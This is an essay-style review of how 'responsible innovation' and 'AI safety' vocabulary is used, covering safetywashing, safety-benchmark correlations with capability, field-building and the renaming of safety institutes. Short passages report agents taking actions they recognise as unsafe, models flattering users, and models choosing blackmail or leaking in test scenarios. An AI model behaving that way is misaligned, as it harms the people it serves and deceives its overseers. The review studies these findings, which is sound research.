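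Von Schomberg had partly answered this in 2013. He accepted that nobody can predict the effects of an innovation and noted that researchers who study technology had abandoned forecasting in the 1970s. Anticipation in this sense means asking "what if", which doesn't require a correct prediction. Stilgoe goes further in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* and treats surprise as something the SPICE project produced. Earlier research had mostly taken the cost and feasibility of spraying particles as settled, but the project's engineers reopened both questions. These replies deal with foresight better than with control, because listing what might go wrong doesn't establish which problems would justify stopping.

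Stelzer's lesson is nearly the opposite of van Oudheusden's. He thinks SPICE shows the dangers of too much participation, and he would return to assessment by experts, including ethicists, for technologies at such an early stage. He says the wider consultation led to the campaigners' petition. That is doubtful, because *The Guardian* had already published articles raising concerns about the balloon, and the people the researchers consulted mostly favoured letting it fly.

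Another complaint is that the phrase spread faster than the practice, and the researchers who developed the framework were among the first to make it. In *Responsible research and innovation* (2012), Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe wrote that the idea might "intuitively feel right" but lacked clarity about its definition, practice and motives. They feared that it could become a new label for business as usual. *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, a chapter by Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, repeats that the term lacks definition. Other academic works have cited the chapter more than 600 times.

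The wording began to soften in October 2013, when the EPSRC made responsible innovation its policy and turned the four dimensions into "anticipate, reflect, engage and act". Owen said that the council felt more comfortable with these words and that the substance was the same. But "act" is weaker than "responsiveness", because going ahead as planned also counts as acting.

In their later work, von Schomberg and Macnaghten mostly blame the institutions around the framework. *Why Responsible Innovation?* (von Schomberg, 2019) lists six deficits in the world's research and innovation system that keep it from delivering what society wants. The interview *Responsible Innovation* (von Schomberg, 2020) calls for radical changes to universities and public research institutes. *The Making of Responsible Innovation* (Macnaghten, 2020) describes democratic control of technology as "at best an unfinished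 project", partly because governments have left it to markets to decide what is good. Both authors may well be right, since a funder that rewards only patents and publications will get little reflexivity. But this defence makes the framework difficult to refute, because its supporters can attribute any failure to institutions that hadn't yet changed enough.

### Maynard's argument from a scenario

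The SPICE panel's review had lasted eleven months without a verdict when the team gave up. An AI company can release several models in that time. *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025) argues that responsible innovation could not keep up with AI if progress became very fast. Andrew Maynard edited the analysis for Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative, which he directs. The analysis uses "AI 2027", a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, laboratories keep their breakthroughs secret and governments race for advantage. Responsible innovation needs time to think, a willingness to share information and a chance to deliberate together, none of which would exist in that scenario.

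Maynard's title page says that OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, prepared the text, and that he reviewed and edited it. It also warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the text contains some. The analysis, dated April 2025, describes the EU's AI Act as a proposal with draft provisions, although the Act had been in force since August 2024. It attributes the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks" to the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, but the declaration doesn't contain it. It cites a LinkedIn post about Stanford University's AI Index, instead of the Index itself, for its claim that fewer than 1% of companies had fully adopted strong data-governance measures. Because Maynard reviewed the text, it's fair to assume he endorses its argument, but readers should check its facts elsewhere before repeating them.

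The argument doesn't depend on those details. "AI 2027" assumes speed and secrecy from the start, so it follows almost automatically that slow, open procedures would fail in that scenario. To apply the conclusion to the real world, Maynard needs evidence that AI development is becoming that fast and that secret. The analysis mentions companies that cut their ethics teams, the 2023 call for a pause that laboratories ignored, and the Trump administration's repeal of an order requiring developers to share safety-test results. These are signs of commercial and political pressure, and the repeal also reduced openness, but none of them shows that there is too little time to deliberate.

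Better evidence of the speed has since appeared. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, a promise that makes sense only if a wait that short could matter. Nobody could organise workshops like the ones for SPICE in that time.

Speed would damage some of the four dimensions more than others. Inclusion is the slowest and would probably be dropped first. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company in a race can still change course, but the public had no part in that decision. The analysis calls the framework's foresight and adaptability "conceptually well-suited to fast-moving AI, if applied", and concludes that responsible innovation is insufficient by itself but not obsolete.

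It recommends treaties to limit computing power, an international inspection agency and licences for large training runs. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, and inspectors can't inspect what they don't know about, so the conditions that would defeat responsible innovation would also defeat most of these remedies. Maynard partly recognises this in warning that waiting until the world resembles the scenario may be too late. If governments slowed the race first, there would also be more time for the deliberation that the scenario rules out.

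### Google's team, and whether the answer may be to stop

Google had a Responsible Innovation Team that reviewed the company's projects against its AI principles. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, the team lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, and some employees doubted whether Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly. Albergotti reported in March 2024 that the company had moved 90% of the team's members to Trust and Safety.

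The people Google moved may have gone on reviewing projects under another name, so the move was not necessarily the end of responsible innovation there, though critics of corporate ethics can easily read it that way. The new name does suggest a change of emphasis, because trust and safety teams at technology companies mostly deal with the abuse of products, whereas responsible innovation includes asking whether to make the product at all. The best evidence would be how many projects Google changed or dropped following a review, before and after the move.

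In its principles, reprinted in *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), Google promises to consider a broad range of social and economic factors and to proceed where it believes that the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks. This commitment covers anticipation and implies that some projects should not go ahead. It is weaker on inclusion because Google itself judges whether the benefits are large enough, whereas someone else decided whether to fund the SPICE scientists' balloon.

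Google's more recent *Our views on AI Policy*, a page that links to a progress report from February 2026, commits the company to "advancing AI — boldly and responsibly". "Responsibly" describes how Google will advance AI, and whether it should do so is no longer in question. The same sentence promises economic opportunity, faster government innovation and scientific breakthroughs, so it also assumes the benefits that von Schomberg wanted people to examine. Google may stop projects in practice, but no decision to continue one would break this commitment. A short introduction to a policy page can't be expected to set out a full procedure, so it is fairer to compare it with other slogans than with the five SPICE criteria.

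Publicly funded programmes use similar language. The ASU analysis describes Responsible AI UK, a £33 million programme that began in 2023 and funds research, training and working groups, including one on public participation. Its mission is to understand "how we should shape the development of AI" for the benefit of people, communities and society. This is closer to the original framework than Google's slogan is, because the programme investigates what direction AI should take and involves the public in that work. But the wording again presupposes that AI will be developed, and a research programme can't stop a company from releasing a model.

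The EPSRC could stop the balloon because it could withhold the money. A company that pays for its own research would have to give someone outside the project a similar power to stop it, but it can use the phrase "responsible innovation" without doing so.

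## Why vague words spread and who benefits

A company that talks about responsible innovation but lets no one stop its projects gets some of the credit for restraint without having to hold back. This works only while listeners can't distinguish it from a company that has given up some control. Critics explain much of the field's vague language this way, and their explanation can be true even if no one planned to deceive.

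### How a word stops being informative

Suppose twenty companies sell AI systems to a government. Ten spend $10 million a year each on careful testing, and the other ten spend nothing. At first "safe" is an engineering term that doesn't help win contracts, so only the companies that test use it. Then officials announce that they prefer suppliers who take safety seriously. Now every company has a reason to call its systems safe, which it can do by testing them or, far more cheaply, by adding a page to its website. Officials who can't inspect the tests can hardly tell the difference.

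After one careless company has put up such a page, ten of the eleven companies that call themselves safe are careful, so officials who trust the word are right 91% of the time. After nine have done so, the officials are right 53% of the time. Once all twenty use the word, officials can't use it to tell the careful companies from the careless ones. The careful companies still pay for their tests but no longer win contracts because of them, and some may start to cut back. A word can keep spreading after it has stopped being informative, because a company that was alone in not calling itself safe would look worse than the rest.

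Careful companies can distinguish themselves from careless ones by offering something that careless ones can't afford to copy. A promise to pay for any damage a system causes, for example, costs little if the system works well and a great deal if it doesn't.

Vague words can also spread without anyone acting dishonestly. For example, a company, a charity and a ministry might draft a joint statement. The company's lawyers strike out a numerical limit, the charity refuses to mention military customers, and the ministry removes a deadline it might miss. The phrase "a shared commitment to safe AI" stays in because nobody objects to it.

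Critics support this account mostly with arguments rather than data. If it is right, companies should use a word less once it loses prestige. A researcher could test this by comparing what AI laboratories told American officials about safety before and after JD Vance dismissed the subject in Paris.

Companies also gain when listeners hear a bigger promise than the speaker made, as in glosslighting. In Marketplace's *The hidden meanings of the AI industry's favorite words* (2024), the journalist Karen Hao discusses "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by prominent industry researchers about systems that behave in ways their designers didn't intend. The paper didn't deal with privacy or bias. A company that works on this kind of safety can truthfully say it invests in safety, and Hao thinks the public will assume that somebody is handling privacy and bias too. She fears lawmakers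 will then write the industry's definitions into regulation. Hao exaggerates slightly when she describes the paper's subject as AI going "rogue", since its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. She also offers no evidence of what the public assumes.

Hao is similarly suspicious of the word "regulation". Sam Altman told Congress that regulating AI was essential, but when artists and writers demanded rules about copyrighted training material, OpenAI said that nobody could train leading models without such material. Hao concludes that the company wanted regulation that would protect its dominance. It may also have sincerely favoured some rules and opposed others, a distinction that is easy to obscure by calling them all "regulation".

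### From greenwashing to safetywashing

By 2022, people worried about losing control of AI had their own name for this behaviour. A contributor to an online forum for alignment researchers proposed "safetywashing", modelled on the environmentalists' term "greenwashing". The contributor illustrated greenwashing with a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The example of safetywashing was a new company that was training models to operate other software and called this the safest path to general intelligence. The contributor hadn't spoken to anyone there and admitted they might be missing something.

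The proposal didn't treat all greenwashing as fraud. Hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably do a little good, and some of the people who put them up care about the environment, but hotels also save on laundry. The contributor expected that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have a similar reason to present their work as alignment.

A later post on another forum warned against "safety-washing". Its author had drafted it before noticing the first, so at least two people had arrived at the same complaint separately. The post suggested that a company might pick whichever approach to safety was most convenient, or set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. The author thought this would confuse people about what matters, lead some of them to work for harmful companies by mistake, and make everyone feel safer than they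 were. Companies would also have less reason to do safety work if they could get the label without it.

One reader objected that the comparison with greenwashing fails in an important way, because anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. People could therefore use the term "safety-washing" to attack those who favour a different approach. The reader thought the arguments about extinction were weak and wanted researchers to prevent harm from existing systems. In the reader's view, this work makes AI safer, yet the post had listed talk of unbiased AI as one possible form of safety-washing. The author welcomed the point but doubted that people know the right approach to the climate or to humane farming as well as the reader implied.

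The objection doesn't apply to every claim. If a company says it uses a fifth of its computing power for safety research, an auditor could check how much goes to the projects on its list without deciding which approach is best. Critics therefore have a stronger case when they accuse a company of misstating what it does than when they accuse it of doing the wrong kind of safety work. Even certification may not resolve the dispute. Another reader, who had studied the Fair Trade movement, reported that after large companies joined, standards seemed to weaken and lax certificates seemed to multiply.

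### Safety tests that track general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to make the charge of safetywashing measurable. They define it as presenting techniques as safety research when they improve a model's safety no more than its other qualities. This can happen without intent to mislead.

Ren and colleagues examined benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models by score. They started with 26 chat models and twelve tests of general ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They calculated the weighted combination of the twelve scores that varied most across models. It captured about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation. Identical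 rankings give 100%, unrelated ones about 0% and reversed ones −100%. They counted anything below 40% as low. By comparison, pairs of general ability tests correlated at 67.5% on average.

In these results, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
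| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people equally by age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

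Scores on around half of the benchmarks studied closely tracked capability. A laboratory could therefore train a larger model and report progress on truthfulness without having worked on it. More capable models were also more prone to flattery and knew more about weapons, so the results don't suggest that greater capability makes models safer overall.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose model A gets 90% of questions right and always reports 90% confidence, while model B gets 60% right and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both score zero on a pure measure of calibration error. On the Brier score, a common alternative where lower is better, A gets 0.09 and B gets 0.24, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models,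 results on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for the pure measure.

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capabilities may still be relevant to safety. If brakes improve whenever cars get more expensive, the brakes still save lives, but brake researchers can't take all the credit. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. The figure of "around half" depends on which tests they counted. QuALITY, a reading test, is on the list only because researchers used it in experiments on supervising models more capable than people.

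Ren and colleagues suggest three sources of safetywashing. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies report flattering scores when the public or regulators are watching, and applicants describe ordinary research as safety to win grants. In their one clear example, Google DeepMind measured safety using results on a set of questions that a bias benchmark had included for comparison. But the correlations show only that safetywashing would be easy, not how common it is or which of the three sources accounts for most of it.

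### What later tests found

Later research supports the warning about benchmarks but suggests that the correlations are unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. When the researchers gave equal weight to catching unsafe records and clearing harmless ones, the correlation between R-Judge scores and scores on a general knowledge test was 71%. When they counted only the harmless records, it was 16%, down from 85% for the first nine models they tested.

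A program that answered "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 models on R-Judge's headline score. The benchmarks ranked models very differently. Among 18 models, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers can't substitute one benchmark's score for another's when choosing a model.

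*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks and reports that agents often recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway. This fits the difference between ETHICS and Sycophancy in the table, since more capable models are better at knowing what is right but may not behave better. The review also mentions preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. Wang and colleagues found a hint of this among 21 models, where the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, but the relationship was much weaker among 40 models.

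Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% tested only for known risks and 79% relied on pass or fail rates. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones.

The paper proposes multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, requests for sexual content were more than 100 times as common. By this method, the model would answer a request about self-harm about once in 90,000 queries and one for sexual content about once in 110. The paper's table gives a much lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula. The method estimates exposure but leaves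 out severity, and one answer about self-harm could do more damage than hundreds about sex.

If specialists have this much trouble interpreting a safety score, officials choosing between twenty suppliers will have even more. Companies can then publish whichever scores look best, using them much as they use the word "safe".

### The community that formed around the word

Funders and employers also need to decide what counts as safety work. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the people who make many of these decisions became a community. They looked at web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions. They began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through the FTX Future Fund, which closed after his exchange went bankrupt.

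On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed describes how students joined campus groups and read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours directed people to jobs at AI companies and elsewhere. Researchers posted work on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. Ahmed met people who wore the merchandise of effective altruism, a movement that funded much of this activity, but said they didn't share its beliefs and just liked the community. Ahmed thought most interviewees were earnest.

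Money also reached people outside the community. Ahmed says in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the FTX fund paid for some computer science professors to take time off teaching, and that they saw it as just another grant. She adds that forum members sometimes advised one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. A neutral label like "AI safety" would make those links easier to leave out, though people might also leave them out because they don't consider themselves part of the movement.

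Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues infer from these observations that several overlapping groups form a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and that its members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations ensure its continuing influence. The first inference seems sound. The second is harder to establish, because AI improved dramatically in the same years, and officials might have become worried about it without the community's help.

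Ahmed has since argued that philanthropists spread the community's ideas by paying for fellowships that place journalists in major newsrooms. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety, and suggests that readers will mistake their views for a consensus. That fraction is well above safety's share of papers at leading AI conferences, but the lists are meant to reflect influence rather than publication, and they ought to include people who have influenced governments.

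Funding has also changed since the study. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Those investors expect a profit, which gives the start-ups a new reason to call their products safety products. The analysis also suggests that grants don't fully determine what people study, since research on what models compute internally received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The grant total probably excludes what AI companies spend on their own researchers, so money may still explain some of the attention.

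Some people close to the field accept part of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual ecosystem, avoiding academia's problems but perhaps also losing some of its strengths. One reader replied on Transformer that this insularity also leaves researchers unable to explain themselves to outsiders. The study itself drew less reaction. When someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader complained that the main point was hard to find.

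Prize competitions are evidence both for and against the view that AI safety is a closed community. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, held a contest for essays that would test its thinking about the risks of advanced AI, and received 135 entries. It separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for publishing the results of a tournament in which experienced forecasters estimated a much lower risk of extinction from AI than experts did. A closed community would be unlikely to reward that. But the funder chose the questions and the winners, so critics who thought it was asking the wrong questions had little reason to enter.

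### The case for leaving words open

People can find a word useful even if they understand it differently. The artist and AI sceptic Salvaggio calls terms like "safety" a "pragmatic vocabulary", because people who expect superintelligence can use them with people who don't. Regulators have little time, so an adviser probably wastes a meeting by spending it on disputes over terminology.

Salvaggio thinks the drawbacks of adopting this vocabulary outweigh the benefits. He says that people who considered superintelligence inevitable shaped it, and that anyone who uses other words sounds like an outsider. He has heard people apologise for sounding sceptical before they raise a doubt. Events since he wrote in October 2025 have made his own doubts about the technology harder to agree with, but his description of how people talk doesn't depend on those doubts.

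Several older theories explain why words that are open to interpretation can help. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of an early twentieth-century zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director wanted evidence for his theories about evolution, amateur naturalists wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted payment. They all worked with the same specimens and maps without agreeing on why these mattered. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects. Wang applies the term to "safety" in a comparison of two policy documents.

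People who borrow the idea often forget that the museum also had strict rules. The director told collectors exactly how to preserve each animal and what to record about where they found it, so people could disagree about a specimen's purpose and still rely on its label. An incident report could do the same for AI. A company, a regulator and an ethics researcher might disagree about which failures matter and still use a form that records the date, the system and who was hurt.

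The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that organisations shouldn't always try to be clear. An ambiguous goal lets people with different reasons work towards it and an organisation change its methods without first winning an argument about its purpose. He called this strategic ambiguity. He also recognised that it helps people in charge deny what they seemed to say and keep their positions, so his theory supports both sides of the dispute about AI companies.

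In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People disagree about what these concepts require and can't settle the disagreement by choosing a definition, but arguing about it can still improve everyone's understanding. If "safety" is such a concept, it is a mistake to demand one agreed meaning.

Gallie added a condition that weakens the comparison. The rivals must trace their versions of the concept to a shared example, because otherwise they may be using one name for different things. Democrats of many kinds can look back to the same revolutions, but Yudkowsky and Nelson don't agree on what AI safety originally included. Aviation might serve as the shared example, since both Anthropic and its critics among safety engineers refer to it. It is a good model for preventing crashes but offers little guidance on biased hiring.

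### When the coalition has to choose

A vague word is most useful to a coalition when its members can each act for their own reasons. Suppose trade unions, researchers worried about extinction and a group of AI companies all want a national AI safety institute. Each can lobby ministers without agreeing with the others about what "safety" means. If they insisted on settling that first, the institute might never be created.

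The institute then opens with enough money for one large project. The unions want an audit of hiring tools, the researchers want to know whether models resist being shut down, and the companies want a quick certificate to show customers. The institute was funded to work on "safety", which covers all three projects, so the director can't use the word to choose between them. If she divides the money equally, each project may be too small to find anything. If she postpones the decision, the companies may end up making it, because they are the ones who can offer staff, data and access to models. Even if they never asked for a vague word, they benefit from it at this stage because they have the resources to decide what it means in practice.

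Even if the coalition couldn't agree on what to work on, it could have avoided some of this by agreeing at the start on how to decide. It might have given each group a vote on the first project, or reserved part of the budget for harms that existing systems cause. A group that refuses even to discuss a procedure probably expects to do better without one.

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, observes that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used "safe" AI to bring rival camps together. The order addressed harms in housing, work and education, and set technical rules for the most powerful models. Although "safe" is a broad word, it did not prevent decisions here, because officials wrote specific duties under it, such as requiring some developers to share their test results.

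Chen worries that the word "safety" keeps some decisions off the agenda. It leads naturally to standards, audits and reports, which are ways to manage a system whose existence is taken for granted, and less naturally to questions about constant surveillance or workers' loss of power. He compares this with the Truman administration, which presented protection for Black Americans as a "right to safety" from lawless violence. According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, this directed reformers towards modernising the police and made it harder to object to lawful violence. The comparison is a warning, not evidence about AI, and a campaign with a more exact slogan might have won nothing from Truman.

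## How practitioners have responded

People who work on AI have responded to criticism of their vocabulary by renaming organisations, writing definitions, working on shared problems without agreeing on a name for them, and replacing adjectives with commitments that outsiders can check.

### New names for the safety institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers, such as the use of AI for cyber-attacks, fraud and making chemical weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name only described its work more accurately, and ministers had little reason to rule out work on bias.

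The institute's work gives some support to both accounts. Before the change, it had covered AI's influence on democracy, which stretches the idea of security. Afterwards, it and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, set up a team on criminal misuse. But in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, and that December it reported on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, still counted the institute's papers as AI safety when they compared that field with AI ethics. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think-tank RUSI, suggests that continued spending on the institute shows a willingness to defend the legacy of the 2023 safety summit.

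The clearest change was the exclusion of bias, to which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a separate British research body, objected at the time. It is unclear how much work this ended, because the announcement didn't include the number of people who had been studying bias at the institute that excluded it. Even if nobody had been, researchers who want to investigate unfairness in benefits software now know not to apply there.

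"Security" is not obviously a clearer word than "safety". Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or the effects of advanced AI on national security. Their own definition is closer to the first. The British institute mostly uses the word to mean protecting the public from criminals and hostile states that have AI. Khlaaf would call much of that safety, because it protects the world from a system.

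In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre continued the old institute's work of testing models from American laboratories for dangers such as help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons. It also became responsible for protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation measured how easily attackers could hijack agents running on the models, which the old institute might well have tested. It also counted how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, which few definitions of safety would cover.

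In both countries, the people who chose the new name also set the priorities, so changes in the work can't simply be attributed to the name. An American institute that had kept the word "safety" would still have answered to Lutnick. The name is better evidence of what a government wanted than of what the staff went on to do.

The international meetings on AI changed their name too, from "AI Safety Summit" for the first, held in Britain in 2023, to "AI Action Summit" for the one in Paris in February 2025. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, saw the new name as a sign of changed priorities. At the earlier meetings, companies had made specific commitments to let safety institutes test their systems. The 799-word Paris statement emphasized economic opportunity and called for AI to be "trustworthy". The United States and Britain declined to sign it, and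 the British government complained that it lacked practical clarity.

The international network that the safety institutes formed in 2024 has also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is not a catchy name but does describe what the members do.

Some of these distinctions disappear in translation. The Spanish word *seguridad* means both safety and security, so a Spanish newspaper could have reported the British change without being able to show what had changed. Similarly, a declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris in November 2026 is a call for "AI safety and security" in English but a call for *seguridad* in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

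### A taxonomy and the vote that recommended it

Gekker and colleagues recommend a standard taxonomy of definitions that relates "AI security" to neighbouring terms such as safety, alignment, control and trustworthiness. It is on their list of priorities for the whole field, and how they compiled that list affects how much weight the recommendation deserves.

They began with interviews and a workshop, where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated possible projects for importance on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. The researchers then searched for existing efforts of the same kind and combined the three figures:

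*cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))*

The last term divides the benefit among the organisations doing the same work, so if three are already writing taxonomies, a fourth gets a quarter of it. The taxonomy ranked tenth of 68 projects under this formula. The published table omits a higher-scoring proposal for auditing AI companies, so the taxonomy appears there in ninth place. That proposal appears only in a separate list of the ten most important projects, which doesn't include the taxonomy. The taxonomy's importance score was 15.2, about a third of the score for the top project, a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The taxonomy scored higher than that project on cost-effectiveness, by 0.51 to 0.18, because the formula also accounts for effort and competition.

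The score of 15.2, and with it the evidence that a taxonomy is one of the field's best investments, depends heavily on one expert's rating. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the experts. A single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. The published average and standard deviations for the taxonomy fit only one combination of ten ratings, which is one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. If the expert who gave it a 5 had given it a 4, its importance would have fallen to 6.2 and its cost-effectiveness to about 0.21, and it would have dropped out of the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion may amplify extreme ratings. Most of the ten experts still thought a taxonomy worth having.

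They propose a non-binding glossary that records rival definitions and explains who uses each. They also suggest workshops at which different research communities compare terms, surveys of actual usage, and a search for ambiguous words in laws such as the EU's AI Act. They warn against standardising too early, because some disputes about words are really disputes about substance. For example, a glossary could record both Yudkowsky's and Nelson's accounts of what "AI safety" originally meant, and both could approve the entry while still disagreeing.

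Even people who distrust the labels find it hard to write without them. In a glossary published with their essay on the quarrel between the two camps, Bristow and colleagues object to nearly every name for either side. In their view, "short term" is wrong for bias and inequality, which will be around for a long time, and it makes the people who study them sound short-sighted. "Long term" is wrong for loss of control if that could do serious harm within a decade. "Ethics" is an odd name for one camp, since concern for future generations is also an ethical position. They also think "misalignment" can be a euphemism, for instance when a biased system deprives someone of a job. They still call the two stereotypes "Ethics" and "Alignment", with capital letters, because they need names for them.

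Other writers have tried to split "alignment" into two terms. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, a forum post, proposes "aimability" for getting a system to do what its developer, owner or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that would lead to the best outcomes. The first is close to Christiano's narrow definition of alignment. The distinction is useful, but laboratories still use "alignment" for both. A commenter on another post, *The problem with the word alignment*, preferred to add detail to existing terms rather than persuade people to give them up. A phrase like "aligned with the user's instructions" is longer than "aligned", but writers can use it without anyone's agreement, and readers don't have to learn a new word.

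### Plainer words, and whether a community can adopt them

LaCroix and colleagues want literal descriptions in place of suggestive terms. They assign most of the responsibility for this to the people who build AI systems, especially at the most influential companies, and some to journalists, who can decline to repeat a misleading term. They don't object to all metaphors. Computer scientists borrowed the idea of reward from psychologists who studied learning in animals, and neuroscientists later used the resulting algorithms to explain how dopamine neurons work. Everyone involved could treat the metaphor as provisional. Their example of a metaphor that spread beyond science is Darwin's "fitness", which had terrible social consequences.

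Practitioners also mention "bug", the plainer word the field once used when an older kind of AI program, built from explicit logical rules, did something its developer hadn't intended. "Misaligned" is grander and suggests a clash of values. But "bug" could also mislead, because it suggests a faulty line of code that a programmer can find and correct, and developers of a language model usually can't point to such a line. A literal replacement would have to be something like "behaves in ways its developers did not intend", which is accurate but too long for a headline.

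Researchers worried about AI risk have made similar complaints about their own terms. *Dreams of AI alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that suggestive names have distorted the case for AI accidents. For example, someone who calls a training signal a "reward" may start to assume that the trained system wants it. One reader replied that such terms do little harm to people who have worked with them enough to think about the actual process. That defence is reasonable for engineers, but it doesn't help a minister who will never train a model. The reader also separated the complaint about terms from the post's far bolder claim that much of the case for accident risk depends on word games. The distinction matters because an argument can be sound even if its terms are badly chosen.

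In a separate forum discussion, people disagreed over whether such language can be reformed. One, who had spent almost a decade in advertising agencies, said staff there also complained about jargon, but nothing ever changed because language doesn't work that way. Another answered that lawyers, scientists and analytic philosophers had made their language more precise, so others could too if they had the incentive. A third doubted the examples, saying that economists use some terms very loosely and that scientists who write carefully in journals are much less careful in lectures and letters, where a lot of the thinking happens.

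These views are easier to combine than the participants suggested. Lawyers chat as loosely as anyone else, but they define terms in a contract because a judge may have to apply them. Language seems to stay precise in documents that somebody will rely on, and when mistakes have consequences. That suggests AI researchers should worry less about how they talk to one another and more about the wording of system cards, safety policies and evidence to parliaments.

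### Experiments on wording

The case for changing words is stronger if the words affect what people believe. Markus Langer and colleagues tested this in a paper for CHI 2022, a conference on how people use computers. They had noticed researchers and journalists calling the same decision-making software an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence", apparently at random. They varied the term in two experiments. In the first, 397 people answered questions about the system's properties, and in the second, 622 people judged systems in particular uses. The term affected how complex people thought a system was, and in some cases how much they trusted it. Langer and colleagues warned that companies could exploit this.

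In a later experiment, reported in a 2024 paper, Nanna Inie and colleagues described fictional AI products to 954 people. Some descriptions used human-like language, such as saying that a system knows or decides things, and others avoided it. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like language. The combination of the kind of product and the kind of human-like language seemed to matter more. Age was the only personal characteristic linked to a preference for one style.

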